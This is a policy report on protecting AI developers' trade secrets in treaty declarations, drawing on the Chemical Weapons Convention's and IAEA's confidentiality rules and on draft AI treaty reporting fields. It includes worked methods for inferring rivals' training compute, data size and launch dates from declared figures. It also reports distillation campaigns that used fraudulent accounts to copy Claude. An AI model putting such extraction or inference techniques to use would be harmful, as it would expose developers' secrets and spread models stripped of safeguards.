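# Protecting AI developers' trade secrets in treaty declarations

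## What is a treaty declaration, and why does it hold trade secrets?

A treaty declaration is a report that a treaty obliges a state to file about activities on its territory, including those of private companies. In arms control, the state declares what it has and what it does, and an international organisation, the treaty body, compares this baseline with what its inspectors find. A treaty that limited or monitored the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would probably need something similar, since outsiders cannot easily see what a company trains, or on what. But the facts that show compliance are often ones a company keeps from its competitors. Two existing treaty systems have the same problem.

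The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since April 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons. Its treaty body is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The Convention covers private plants because many chemicals have both peaceful and military uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in inks and dyes but is also one step away from mustard gas. Satellites are little help in distinguishing peaceful from military use, so the negotiators settled on company reports and factory visits. The US Office of Technology Assessment, in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), called this a fundamental change in arms control. Earlier agreements had mostly limited deployed weapons and, with rare exceptions, left manufacturers alone.

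The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses reports and inspections, called safeguards, to check that nuclear material is not diverted to weapons. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. This duty applies regardless of who owns the plant, so it covers a commercial enrichment company as fully as a state laboratory. Operators give inventories and plant designs to their government, which reports to the agency under agreements that have their own secrecy clauses.

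### Why the state files and the company does not

Treaties bind the states that join them, called States Parties. A chemical firm's government, rather than the firm itself, owes the OPCW a declaration, and it has to use domestic law to get the facts from the firm. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that the US government would be responsible for every company on its territory, including foreign-owned subsidiaries.

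The National Authority usually does this work, collecting data from companies and passing it to the treaty body. Under India's bill to implement the Convention, reproduced by the legal database Indian Kanoon, the same office would collect the data, check declarations for accuracy and completeness, negotiate the terms of inspections and protect confidential information.

Companies have little legal room to withhold information required for a declaration, even if they want to keep it from competitors. Tanzman and Kellman (2000), in *Collecting Information at the National Level for Declaration*, compared the laws that states had passed to collect this information. New Zealand let a senior official demand information from anyone by written notice. Japan made manufacturers of certain chemicals hold a permit and keep a production diary for the ministry. Canada could punish a failure to report with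 up to five years in prison or a fine of up to $500,000. Tanzman and Kellman argued that too few firms would comply without a penalty.

### What makes something a trade secret

Confidential business information is technical or commercial information that gives its holder an advantage because competitors lack it. Tanzman and Kellman's examples include formulas, production methods, drawings, cost reports and customer lists. Trade secrets are the core of the category. Under the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that about half the US states had adopted by 1993, a trade secret is information that took at least some effort or expense to produce and has actual or potential commercial value because others do not have it. The holder must also take concrete steps to keep it secret.

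To get a patent, by contrast, an inventor publishes a detailed description of the invention and in return gets a temporary monopoly. In 1993 a US patent lasted 17 years from the date it was granted, and it now generally lasts 20 years from filing. During that time nobody else may use the invention, even if they came up with it independently. A trade secret needs no registration and is protected for as long as it stays secret, but the law doesn't protect it against a rival who makes the same discovery or works it out by taking the product apart.

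So a leak harms a trade secret in a way that it cannot harm a patent. A court may fine the leaker or award the owner damages, but it cannot make competitors forget what they have read. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the first sign of a theft is often a foreign competitor's similar product, priced without the cost of the research, and the owner must still prove in court that someone stole the information.

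Chemical firms nonetheless leave much of their know-how unpatented. Some improves a known process too slightly to qualify, some would help a rival design around the patent if disclosed in it, and some would be hard to defend in countries that enforce patents weakly. A firm protects this know-how only by keeping it secret, so a reporting duty puts it at most risk.

Commercial secrecy differs from national-security classification. A government classifies information because its release would harm the state, and only the government can lift the restriction. A trade secret belongs to a company, which bears the harm if it is released. An official who passes a firm's production method to a friendly foreign government may ruin the firm without harming national security. A government therefore has its own reasons to guard classified material, but how carefully it guards a company's secrets depends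 on domestic law and on how much it values the industry.

### The path of one declared figure

Suppose a firm made 40 tonnes of thiodiglycol last year. The figure is in the firm's production records and can leak from them before any treaty is involved. The Office of Technology Assessment cites a 1992 survey of industrial espionage in which eight of the eleven chemical companies that replied had suffered attempts to take proprietary information. Current or former employees were involved in 37 percent of the 21 incidents they reported, and foreign firms or governments in 35 percent. The sample is tiny, and victims were probably more likely to reply, as the office acknowledged, but the survey gives some idea of the risk a firm faces even without a treaty.

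The firm then reports the figure to its government. According to Tanzman and Kellman, Sweden's report on the past year was due on 15 January and its report on the coming year on 15 September. The September report matters more to a competitor because it covers plans. The National Authority collected the data itself in Canada and the United Kingdom, but another agency collected it in Japan, South Korea and New Zealand, which means more officials see it.

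At this point the firm loses control of its figure. Staff may handle it carelessly or pass it to contractors and other agencies, and a law on public access to government records may require its release. A study for the Chemical Manufacturers Association, a US trade body, found that many chemical companies obtained their rivals' compliance reports by hiring law firms or consultants to request them anonymously. According to the same study, a trained engineer could reconstruct a company's process by combining individually harmless pieces of data. Tanzman and Kellman suggested several precautions for the government office: signed confidentiality pledges, secure computers, and a record of everyone who has received the data. Each state decides how many of these to adopt.

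Next the government adds the firm's figure to those of other plants and sends the declaration to The Hague. This doesn't hide the firm's figure if it is the country's only producer, because the national total is then that firm's output. The government also chooses how much detail to send and which parts to mark as confidential, and it need not follow the company's own marking. Tanzman and Kellman advised sending only what the Convention requires. Inside the treaty body, someone might steal secrets or let them slip in conversation. The Office of Technology Assessment expected inspectors to discuss their work among themselves and thought they could reveal secrets unintentionally that way.

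Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, the Convention's rules on secrecy, the organisation routinely gives the initial and annual declarations to the other States Parties so that they can check that everyone complies. The Convention has 193 members, so the 40-tonne figure may reach governments whose own companies make thiodiglycol, and whose trade secret laws may be strict or almost absent. Foreign owners of trade secrets usually get the same legal protection as domestic ones, but Tanzman and Kellman observe that this is of little use where domestic owners have almost none.

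How much risk all this adds is debatable. Before the Convention took effect, the Office of Technology Assessment predicted that its reports and inspections would increase the industry's exposure only marginally, because a spy had easier options, such as bribing an employee. But the better a company guards its secrets in-house, the more a copy in a government office adds to the risk.

### What an AI declaration would be about

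The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. A developer is a company that trains such models. Five kinds of information about a developer's work recur in proposals for reporting.

- **Architecture** is the design of a model: its type, its size and its internal arrangement. It is the nearest thing to a chemical firm's process diagram.
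- **Weights** are the numbers that a model learns in training. They amount to the finished product in the form of a file, and whoever holds them can run the model without having paid for the training.
- **Training data** is the text, code, images and other material from which the model learns. How a developer selects, cleans and mixes it can be as valuable as the material itself.
- **Training compute** is the total arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would do about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days if they never idled; real training runs get only part of that.
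- **Compute plans** set out how many chips a developer intends to buy or rent, where and when, and what it means to train on them. They resemble the Swedish report on the coming year.

Training compute is the most likely starting point for a treaty, because it needs chips, buildings and electricity, which all leave traces that others can check. The UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates that training compute has doubled about every six months over the past decade, a roughly millionfold increase. The Board also describes a possible reporting system in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company supplying the computing power would verify the notice before granting access. If the notice went to the government first, it would follow much the same path as the tonnage of thiodiglycol, except that the computing supplier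 would also hold the information.

Two features make the AI case harder than the chemical one. First, only a few companies can train frontier models, so a national total would often point to one or two of them. Second, the line between commercial and state secrets is less clear. The Board notes that major powers increasingly regard frontier AI as a matter of national security, and that even basic facts such as the location or capacity of computers could reveal other strategically sensitive information. A government might therefore want to withhold a figure to protect its own secrets as well as the developer's.

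### Where AI treaty-making stands in late 2026

No treaty in force in early December 2026 requires states to declare frontier training. The closest thing to a general AI treaty is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) describes it as the first legally binding international treaty in the field. By September 2026 it had 21 signatures, including those of the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. China has not signed. The convention takes effect only after five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe members. In October, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed one, by the European Union.

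Even in force, that convention would lead to the disclosure of few trade secrets. Its parties must report on the measures they take to carry it out, but they do not have to give the size or contents of a training run. Each party also has some choice in how to deal with private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to them, the European Union will do so through its own AI Act, and Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures".

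Work at the United Nations is at an earlier stage. Governments met in Geneva in July 2026 for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance to discuss rules, not to make a treaty, GDN Online reported. On 23 November, at the close of a summit in Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres called on member states to begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. He proposed that it include common approaches to testing, "basic transparency requirements" and independent oversight of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He wanted states to develop the framework within a year, Xinhua reported in *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that cooperation would also mean common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's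 *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

A duty to declare training runs could fit under transparency or verification, but so far it is only a possibility, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December. There are no AI declarations to study, so the evidence on how a treaty would treat developers' secrets has to come from the record of the chemical and nuclear treaties, national rules that already require AI developers to report to governments, and published proposals for an AI treaty.

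## What would an AI declaration tell a rival?

Two published lists give a fair idea of what an AI declaration might contain. One comes from the reporting rules in a draft treaty on advanced AI, and the other from a form that developers can use to document their models under European Union law.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of AI that far exceeds human abilities. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. States would have to report any run above 10²² FLOP before it started and submit all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the compute. The treaty body could also ask for the finished model and for checkpoints, which are copies of the weights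 saved during training. Each state would also register every group of connected chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Scher and colleagues count the risk of leaks among the drawbacks of their proposal.

The European list is milder and already in use. The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) includes a *Model Documentation Form* in which a developer describes a model. The EU's AI Office can request the items it needs for a particular task. National authorities can get many of these through the AI Office, some with less precise figures. Companies that build products on the model get a shorter version.

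| Field | Draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | EU form, as the AI Office sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Contained in the training code | About 20 words, plus about 100 on the design |
| Parameter count | Contained in the training code | Total, to two significant figures |
| Training compute | Estimate before the run | Total, to two significant figures |
| Training data | All of it, under supervised access | Types, sources, size, and how the developer selected and cleaned it |
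| Training methods | All training code | About 400 words on the process and 200 on the reasons for key choices |
| Cluster and schedule | Location, chip type, number, serial numbers and connections, updated every 90 days | Calendar days, chip-days and energy used; no location |
| Checkpoints | On request, including the final model | None |

The draft treaty covers nearly everything a developer would want to hide. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues from the research organisation RAND, names models, data and code as the information that most needs protection from theft, and the draft would give the treaty body access to all three. But the draft would also ban the largest runs, so the runs states declared would be fairly small. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of late 2024, took about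 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is over their limit. If a treaty monitored frontier training without banning it, the secrets it collected would be much more valuable.

### What each field is worth

A secret loses its value once rivals would have reached the same point without it. In AI this happens quickly. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of how fast better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance, and all three find that it halves every six to eight months. A method that halves compute needs therefore gives a lead of roughly half a year. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought the nearest Chinese company was only about six months behind the United States. Some methods give a longer lead. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, cut compute needs 7.2-fold, or about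 two years' progress at the average pace.

A 20-word description of the architecture reveals little, since a rival already assumes the model is some kind of transformer. The model's exact dimensions are more useful because they spare a rival firm the experiments that led to them. A rival state gains less from them unless it has a developer of its own that can use them. The dimensions go out of date with the next generation of designs.

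The **parameter count** is mostly of commercial interest. A model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. A competitor can therefore use the count to estimate what an answer costs to produce and how far the developer could cut its price. A state can estimate how many chips it would need to run a similar model for its own agencies. The count stays useful as long as the developer sells the model.

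A rival firm could use a declared figure for **training compute** to estimate what it would have to spend to catch up. A rival state could use it to judge whether its own developers lack chips or skill: if they use as much compute and get worse models, more chips won't close the gap. But the figure goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, so last year's largest training run is about a fifth the size of this year's.

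The **training data** may be worth more than the design of the model. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given test score twelvefold, while better designs cut it 3.7-fold. The two gains were largely independent, so a rival could use a stolen data recipe without copying the rest of the model. But Patel and Han used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP per model, and they suspect that careful selection matters less for large models, which can absorb more low-quality text. The selection method probably becomes outdated about as fast as other methods. Private data, such as licensed archives or conversations with users, stays valuable longer because a rival can't collect it independently. Knowing the sources would also show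 a rival state which companies and archives are worth spying on.

Disclosure of **training methods** ranges from a 400-word outline in the EU form to the full code in the draft treaty. An expert could learn from the outline which general approach worked. The code also contains the settings and small fixes that make a large run succeed, and a competitor could reuse it directly. Under the draft, runs above 10²² FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list, so the code shouldn't contain any wholly new ideas. But a developer would presumably have to describe a technique to get it added to the list.

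Only some rivals could benefit from a leaked method. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many methods help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his hypothetical example, a technique improves efficiency 1.1-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP and fourfold at 10²⁵. The companies and states with the most chips would gain the most from such a technique.

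The **cluster and schedule** matter to firms and states for different reasons. A competitor wants to know when the next model will arrive and how much capacity the developer will have to serve customers. The cluster's size also shows how much the developer is investing in the model, since 100,000 H100s would cost about $3 billion at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give (about $500,000 for 16), counting the chips alone. A rival state learns where to direct spies, hackers or, in a war, missiles. A building's location stays useful for years, long after the model has launched and the schedule has stopped being useful. According to Scher and colleagues, sites with more than 100,000 chips are hard to hide, and intelligence services can probably find ones with about 10,000. The register would therefore reveal more about small sites, and about how the chips inside connect to each other,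 than about the location of the largest sites.

**Checkpoints** are by far the most valuable field, since one saved late in training is close to the finished product. A rival firm could run it, study it or use it to train its own model, and a state could put it to military use. A stolen checkpoint loses market value as better models appear, perhaps within months, but keeps all its capabilities.

### What the fields reveal together

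A rival can often calculate a field that the developer has left out. A common approximation is that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token of training data, two to make a prediction and four to adjust the model. A rival who knows any two of the total operations, the number of active parameters and the number of tokens can therefore estimate the third.

compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

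Suppose a declaration gives 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 2 × 10¹¹ parameters but not the amount of data. Dividing the compute by six times the parameter count gives 50 trillion tokens. If the chip register also lists a cluster of 100,000 chips, a rival can estimate how long the run will take. If each chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100, and the developer gets 40 percent of that in practice, the cluster does 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and finishes in 1.5 million seconds, or about 17 days. The draft treaty would require a report before the run began, so the rival would know roughly when it would end. Adding a few months for further training and safety tests gives a likely launch date.

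This calculation assumes that the whole cluster works on one run without long interruptions, that the compute figure covers only the main stage of training, and that every parameter is active. The last assumption is often false, because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. A rival that mistakenly used the total parameter count would underestimate the number of training tokens. A 17-day run is also short by current standards. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) put outside estimates of the largest runs at three to four months. A 100-day run on the same cluster would use about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

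A rival has less to guess with the EU form, which has fields for compute, tokens and total parameters. A reader can work out the active parameters from the compute and tokens. If the total is 10¹² and the active count comes to 2 × 10¹¹, the model uses a fifth of its parameters for each token, a design choice that the 20-word description may not mention. The form also gives the length of the run in calendar days and in chip-days (one chip working for one day). Dividing chip-days by calendar days gives the average number of chips. Comparing the compute with what those chips could have done at full speed shows how efficiently the developer used them, which is a good measure of its engineering skill.

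Rounding doesn't always prevent this. National authorities get the training compute only as an order of magnitude, such as 10²⁵ FLOP, but they also get the number of training tokens to one significant figure and the compute for a sample task, such as generating 100,000 tokens, to two. In the example above, generating one token takes about 4 × 10¹¹ operations. Training takes roughly three times as many per token, so multiplying 3 × 4 × 10¹¹ by the 5 × 10¹³ training tokens gives the original 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a rounding error of around 10 percent. This works only if the sample task is ordinary text generation and the model went through its training data once.

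Removing names may not help much either when there are so few developers. The evaluator METR published a graph that identified unreleased Anthropic models only by number. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, compared the models' dates and scores with Anthropic's public releases and guessed that one belonged to the company's Mythos series and that two others were versions of models already on sale. The guesses may be wrong, but one amateur made them with a chatbot, and a competitor could assign a whole team to the task.

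### What outsiders learned from OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026, OpenAI published the previously undisclosed pretraining losses of 13 models. A model's pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts unseen text after the first and usually largest stage of training. OpenAI tested all the models on the same sample of its own code. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), admitted that the numbers would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought that the industry's need for shared safety measures outweighed this.

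Two days later, METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), which fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. METR's fit excluded an unreleased model that OpenAI had included in its chart.

A competitor may be just as interested in the years when loss barely changed. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), published on Don't Worry About the Vase, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they came out almost three years apart. He concluded that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period had come from later stages of training. Lorica (2026) noted in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability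 scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts.

gw went further and combined the chart with public remarks by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. From these, gw estimated that five to six months had passed between two of the company's big training efforts. gw also doubted that the jump in early 2026 needed a dramatic explanation: OpenAI could have fixed a long-standing problem with pretraining, then applied two years of ordinary research all at once with computing power it already had.

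All of this could be wrong. Mowshowitz warned that OpenAI might not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. He also reported that the researcher Toby Ord suspected a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubted this, and that OpenAI acknowledged its test sample was small. Still, outsiders needed only one column of numbers to form a plausible account of a company's research troubles and when they ended.

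Neither the draft treaty nor the EU form has a field for a model's loss, but anyone with a checkpoint can measure it. Ivanov did this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* for models whose developers publish their weights. A treaty body that could request checkpoints could build a similar record of every developer it monitored.

Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, soon responded with a similar disclosure. On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, noting that AI companies rarely share such data. A developer loses less by disclosing something if its competitors disclose it too. A treaty that required the same declaration from everyone would have this advantage over a national rule.

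### What rivals know already

A declaration does harm only if rivals learn something new from it, and they already know a lot. Some developers publish most of the fields themselves. For example, DeepSeek's technical report on DeepSeek-V3 gives 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, and 14.8 trillion training tokens. Applying the formula to the active parameters and tokens gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the figure that Scher and colleagues use. Patel and Han could run their experiment only because public designs and datasets existed for every year they studied. A developer that releases its weights and a report like this has few secrets left about the finished model, although it may say little about where its data came from or what it plans next.

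Closed models give away less, but outsiders can still test them. Epoch AI timed how long GPT and Claude models take to begin answering prompts of different lengths, which gives some clue to how they process long texts. But in a separate analysis of reinforcement learning, Epoch AI had to read slopes off charts that had no numbers on one axis. It warned that the results could depend on details outsiders can't see, citing an experiment in which one training method improved more than twice as steeply with added compute as another.

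Rivals can also learn secrets from employees. In 2025 Meta hired researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for a new AI laboratory. Researchers who change jobs may remember which experiments failed, even if they take no files. Some employees do take files. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied thousands of pages about the chips and software in Google's AI supercomputers. Neither the EU form nor the draft treaty's chip register would contain that level of detail.

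The best-documented route is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese companies distilled Claude without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. A later Anthropic report described five campaigns with nearly 200 million exchanges in total and attributed 151 million of those exchanges to Alibaba (reported in Сизов, *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek*, 2026).

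US security agencies have made similar accusations. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. The agencies believe it makes building a frontier model much faster and cheaper. Both Anthropic and the US government have an interest in stressing the threat, and neither has shown how much of China's progress depends on distillation, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out.

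Distillation copies some of what a model can do, but it doesn't reveal how the developer built the model or what it will build next. A well-informed rival would therefore still learn from the data mix, the details of reinforcement learning, the reasons for key design choices, the training code, the checkpoints and the schedule of future runs. It would learn little from the general architecture, the rough size of a model or the location of the biggest data centres. The EU form contains only a few sentences that a rival would find valuable, mostly in the fields on data selection and training choices, while the draft treaty's reports would contain almost everything a rival would want to know.

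### When a leak harms more than its owner

If a competitor learns a launch date, the developer may lose sales, but the public is no worse off. A leaked training method can do wider harm, because it lets other developers reach the same capabilities with less compute.

Such a leak could also weaken the treaty. A limit on training compute works only as long as dangerous models need a lot of it. Scher and colleagues calculate that if methods keep improving at their historical pace, the size of the clusters that inspectors must watch would shrink threefold every year. They therefore propose restricting research as well as training. A leaked method that cut compute needs threefold would match a year of progress. A model that once needed 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the draft's limit, would then need 10²⁴, which the draft allows under supervision.

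Davidson's point about scale makes small groups less of a concern here. If a method helps only in very large runs, a terrorist group with a few dozen chips can't do much with it. A rival state with a large cluster can use it, and is also the most likely to see the declarations, because the draft would have the treaty body share them with both the United States and China.

A stolen checkpoint is dangerous even in the hands of people who could never train a model, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Anthropic warns that models made by illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards against uses such as building biological weapons. A checkpoint from early in training may never have had safeguards, because developers usually add most of them in the later stages. The commercial harm and the public harm diverge most over time for checkpoints. A two-year-old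 checkpoint may be worth nothing to a competitor with a better model, but a group that could not otherwise get such a model might still find it useful for an attack.

A developer's wishes are therefore a poor guide to what a treaty body should guard most closely. The developer may fight to hide a launch date whose disclosure would endanger nobody, then publish a method that makes the treaty's limits easier to evade.

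## How does the Chemical Weapons Convention protect declared information?

The Chemical Weapons Convention limits what a government has to declare about a company and sets rules for everyone who handles the declaration. The limits are the more reliable protection because OPCW staff can't leak information the organisation never received.

Two annexes contain most of the rules. The Verification Annex covers declarations and inspections, and the Confidentiality Annex covers what the OPCW and the States Parties may do with the information they receive. Both annexes are as legally binding as the Convention's articles, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*. The States Parties also adopted a more detailed Policy on Confidentiality in 1997 and last amended it in 2017.

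### What a plant declares

The Convention lists chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemical weapons such as mustard gas and some of their closest precursors, which have few peaceful uses. Schedule 2 contains precursors that industry uses in moderate amounts, including thiodiglycol. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk. For example, according to the OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals*, manufacturers use phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, both former weapons, to make plastics, and shampoos and household cleaners contain triethanolamine, a precursor of nitrogen mustard gas.

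For Schedule 2 chemicals, states declare exact quantities. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, which reproduces the treaty text, gives the declaration threshold as one tonne a year for the group that includes thiodiglycol and one kilogram for the most dangerous chemicals in the schedule. A firm that made 40 tonnes of thiodiglycol is well above the threshold, so its government must declare how much the site made, processed, consumed, imported and exported. The government must also give the plant's capacity and the purposes of production, including any countries the site exported to directly. It declares how much the site expects to make in the next year, and when, at least 60 days before that year begins.

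Sites that make Schedule 3 chemicals need only declare a range for the amount they produce. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site lists five ranges: 30 to 200 tonnes, 200 to 1,000, 1,000 to 10,000, 10,000 to 100,000, and above 100,000. A site that makes 1,100 tonnes of triethanolamine declares the same range as one that makes 9,900 tonnes, so a competitor couldn't tell from the form whether a plant was expanding or half idle. Sites that make 30 tonnes or less declare nothing. The UK government's guide for companies, *Annual past electronic declaration for Schedule 3 Chemicals* (2025), lists the 17 chemicals these rules cover.

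How precise the declared figures must be depends on what inspectors have to check. At a Schedule 2 site, they need exact figures because they compare actual production with the declaration and look for signs that someone has diverted the chemical to weapons. At a Schedule 3 site, a rough figure is enough because their particular aim is to check that nobody is making Schedule 1 chemicals. The OPCW uses the rough figure mainly to determine whether it may inspect the site. It may do so only above 200 tonnes, which is the boundary between the two lowest ranges.

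National totals weaken the protection that the ranges give. Each state also declares how much of each Schedule 3 chemical the whole country made, imported and exported, and it can't give these totals as ranges. If a country has only one producer of a chemical, the national total reveals roughly how much that producer made, even though its own form may give only a range. If there are two producers, either could subtract its own output from the total to find the other's.

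Plants that make organic chemicals outside the schedules declare the least. They come under the Convention if they make more than 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes of a chemical that contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. The state gives a production range and a code for the type of product, but doesn't have to name the chemicals.

Such a short form can lead to unnecessary inspections. According to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022), the organisation often discovers only during an inspection that a plant should not have been declared. Some plants had only mixed pesticides or medicines from purchased ingredients, which doesn't count as production under the Convention. Such errors account for a large proportion of the unnecessary inspections at plants of this kind. An inspection exposes far more than an extra line on a form would, so a company that declares so little may lose more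 secrecy than it gains.

### Rules for the OPCW's staff

Under the Confidentiality Annex, the OPCW may require only the minimum information it needs to do its work efficiently and on time, and it must specify as precisely as possible what states must provide. Inspectors may likewise ask only for what their task requires, and may not record unrelated information they learn by chance.

Information becomes confidential if the state that supplied it says so. The OPCW's Director-General can also declare it confidential if a leak could reasonably be expected to harm that state or the working of the Convention. When deciding, the Director-General has to consider possible damage to a company and any advantage a competitor might gain.

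OPCW employees see confidential information only if they need it for their work. Each post has a written description of its access rights, and seniority alone gives no right to see anything. The OPCW (2017) requires a record of each time an employee consults a confidential file, and regular audits of access to computer files. Staff must also store information under codes that don't identify the plant, as far as effective verification allows. These codes only help against a reader who knows little about the industry, because a competitor could probably recognise a plant from its product and size.

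Photographs and plans that inspectors need only for inspecting one plant can be kept locked up at that plant between visits instead of being sent to The Hague. This is probably the Annex's best protection for a company, because a thief would have to break into the plant rather than an office that holds files from many countries.

Every OPCW employee signs an individual secrecy agreement that lasts for the period of employment and five years afterwards. The Confidentiality Annex separately forbids former staff from ever revealing what they learned, but legal action may be harder after the personal agreement expires. Five years is short for a chemical process that a company may use for decades. It would be long enough for most AI training methods, although a checkpoint could still be dangerous after that time.

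The OPCW must also notify a state at least 30 days before it clears an employee to see confidential information about activities there. The state can therefore find out in advance who will read its companies' data, but the Annex gives it no right to refuse clearance for office staff. A company hears of the notice only if its government passes it on.

### Three classes of secrecy

The OPCW sorts confidential information into three classes according to how much harm a leak could do and how much it could help someone else.

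| Class | Effect of a leak on the Convention, a state or a company | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW Restricted | Would be prejudicial | General reports on verification, routine confidential letters |
| OPCW Protected | May cause substantial damage | Unpublished details of production processes, general information on costs and sales, inspection reports |
| OPCW Highly Protected | Would cause serious damage, for example to commercial secrecy | Process flow diagrams, site plans, samples, customer lists with the quantities sold |

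A declaration can belong to any of the three classes, depending on how sensitive the state considers it. The class determines how staff must treat it. For example, an employee needs written authorisation for the particular case to see Highly Protected information, and normally needs the recorded consent of an authorised senior colleague to copy it. Every copy gets a number. The classification lasts indefinitely unless the state has set an end date, and the OPCW can't lower or remove it without the state's written consent.

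The state, not the company, has the right to classify declared information, and it need not follow the company's own marking. The examples in the Policy are only guidance, so a government may choose a higher or lower class than they suggest. The company can't avoid this by sending information directly to the OPCW, because only an official representative of the state can submit it.

A government could also forget to classify a figure. The declaration forms have a column in which officials mark the class of each field. If they leave it blank, the OPCW assumes the field is unclassified unless a covering letter, header or footer indicates otherwise. Under the Policy, if unmarked information looks confidential, the Director-General should give it a provisional class and consult the state. But a tonnage figure may not look confidential to someone who doesn't know the market.

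In a supplement to its handbook, the OPCW (2008) told National Authorities that it doesn't release any information it receives from a state to the public without that state's consent, even if it is unclassified. Staff handle a figure with no classification mark less carefully, but they still can't publish it without consent.

### What other governments receive

The OPCW must send States Parties the declared information that the Convention entitles them to see, even if it is classified as Highly Protected, and the state that supplied it can't prevent this. The Policy treats States Parties as having an "unquestionable need to know" whether the others are complying. The classification only determines how carefully the OPCW and the recipients must handle the information.

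Each recipient must use the information only for purposes connected with the Convention. It should protect the information at least as well as it protects its own comparable information, and must explain how on request. This standard varies from state to state, as trade secret laws do.

Which parts of a declaration the OPCW sends to other states matters more to a company than how the declaration is classified, but the Confidentiality and Verification Annexes are hard to reconcile on this point. Under the Confidentiality Annex, States Parties routinely receive each other's declarations, which could mean the whole form. Under the Verification Annex's narrower rule for industrial sites, other states receive, on request, a list of the declared sites with only some of the details.

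| Field | Schedule 2 declaration | Schedule 3 declaration | In the list for other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site name, owner and address | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Main activities of each plant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Name and structure of the chemical | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Production capacity | Yes | No | No |
| Amount made last year | Exact total | Range | No |
| Amount planned for next year | Exact total, with periods of production | Range | No |
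| Purpose of production | Yes | Yes | No |

In practice, other governments get redacted declarations twice a year. The OPCW's notes do not list what its staff remove, but they probably remove the fields that the Verification Annex leaves out. If they do, a foreign government learns that the firm makes thiodiglycol and where, but not that it made 40 tonnes. The national total, if the government receives it, could still reveal that figure.

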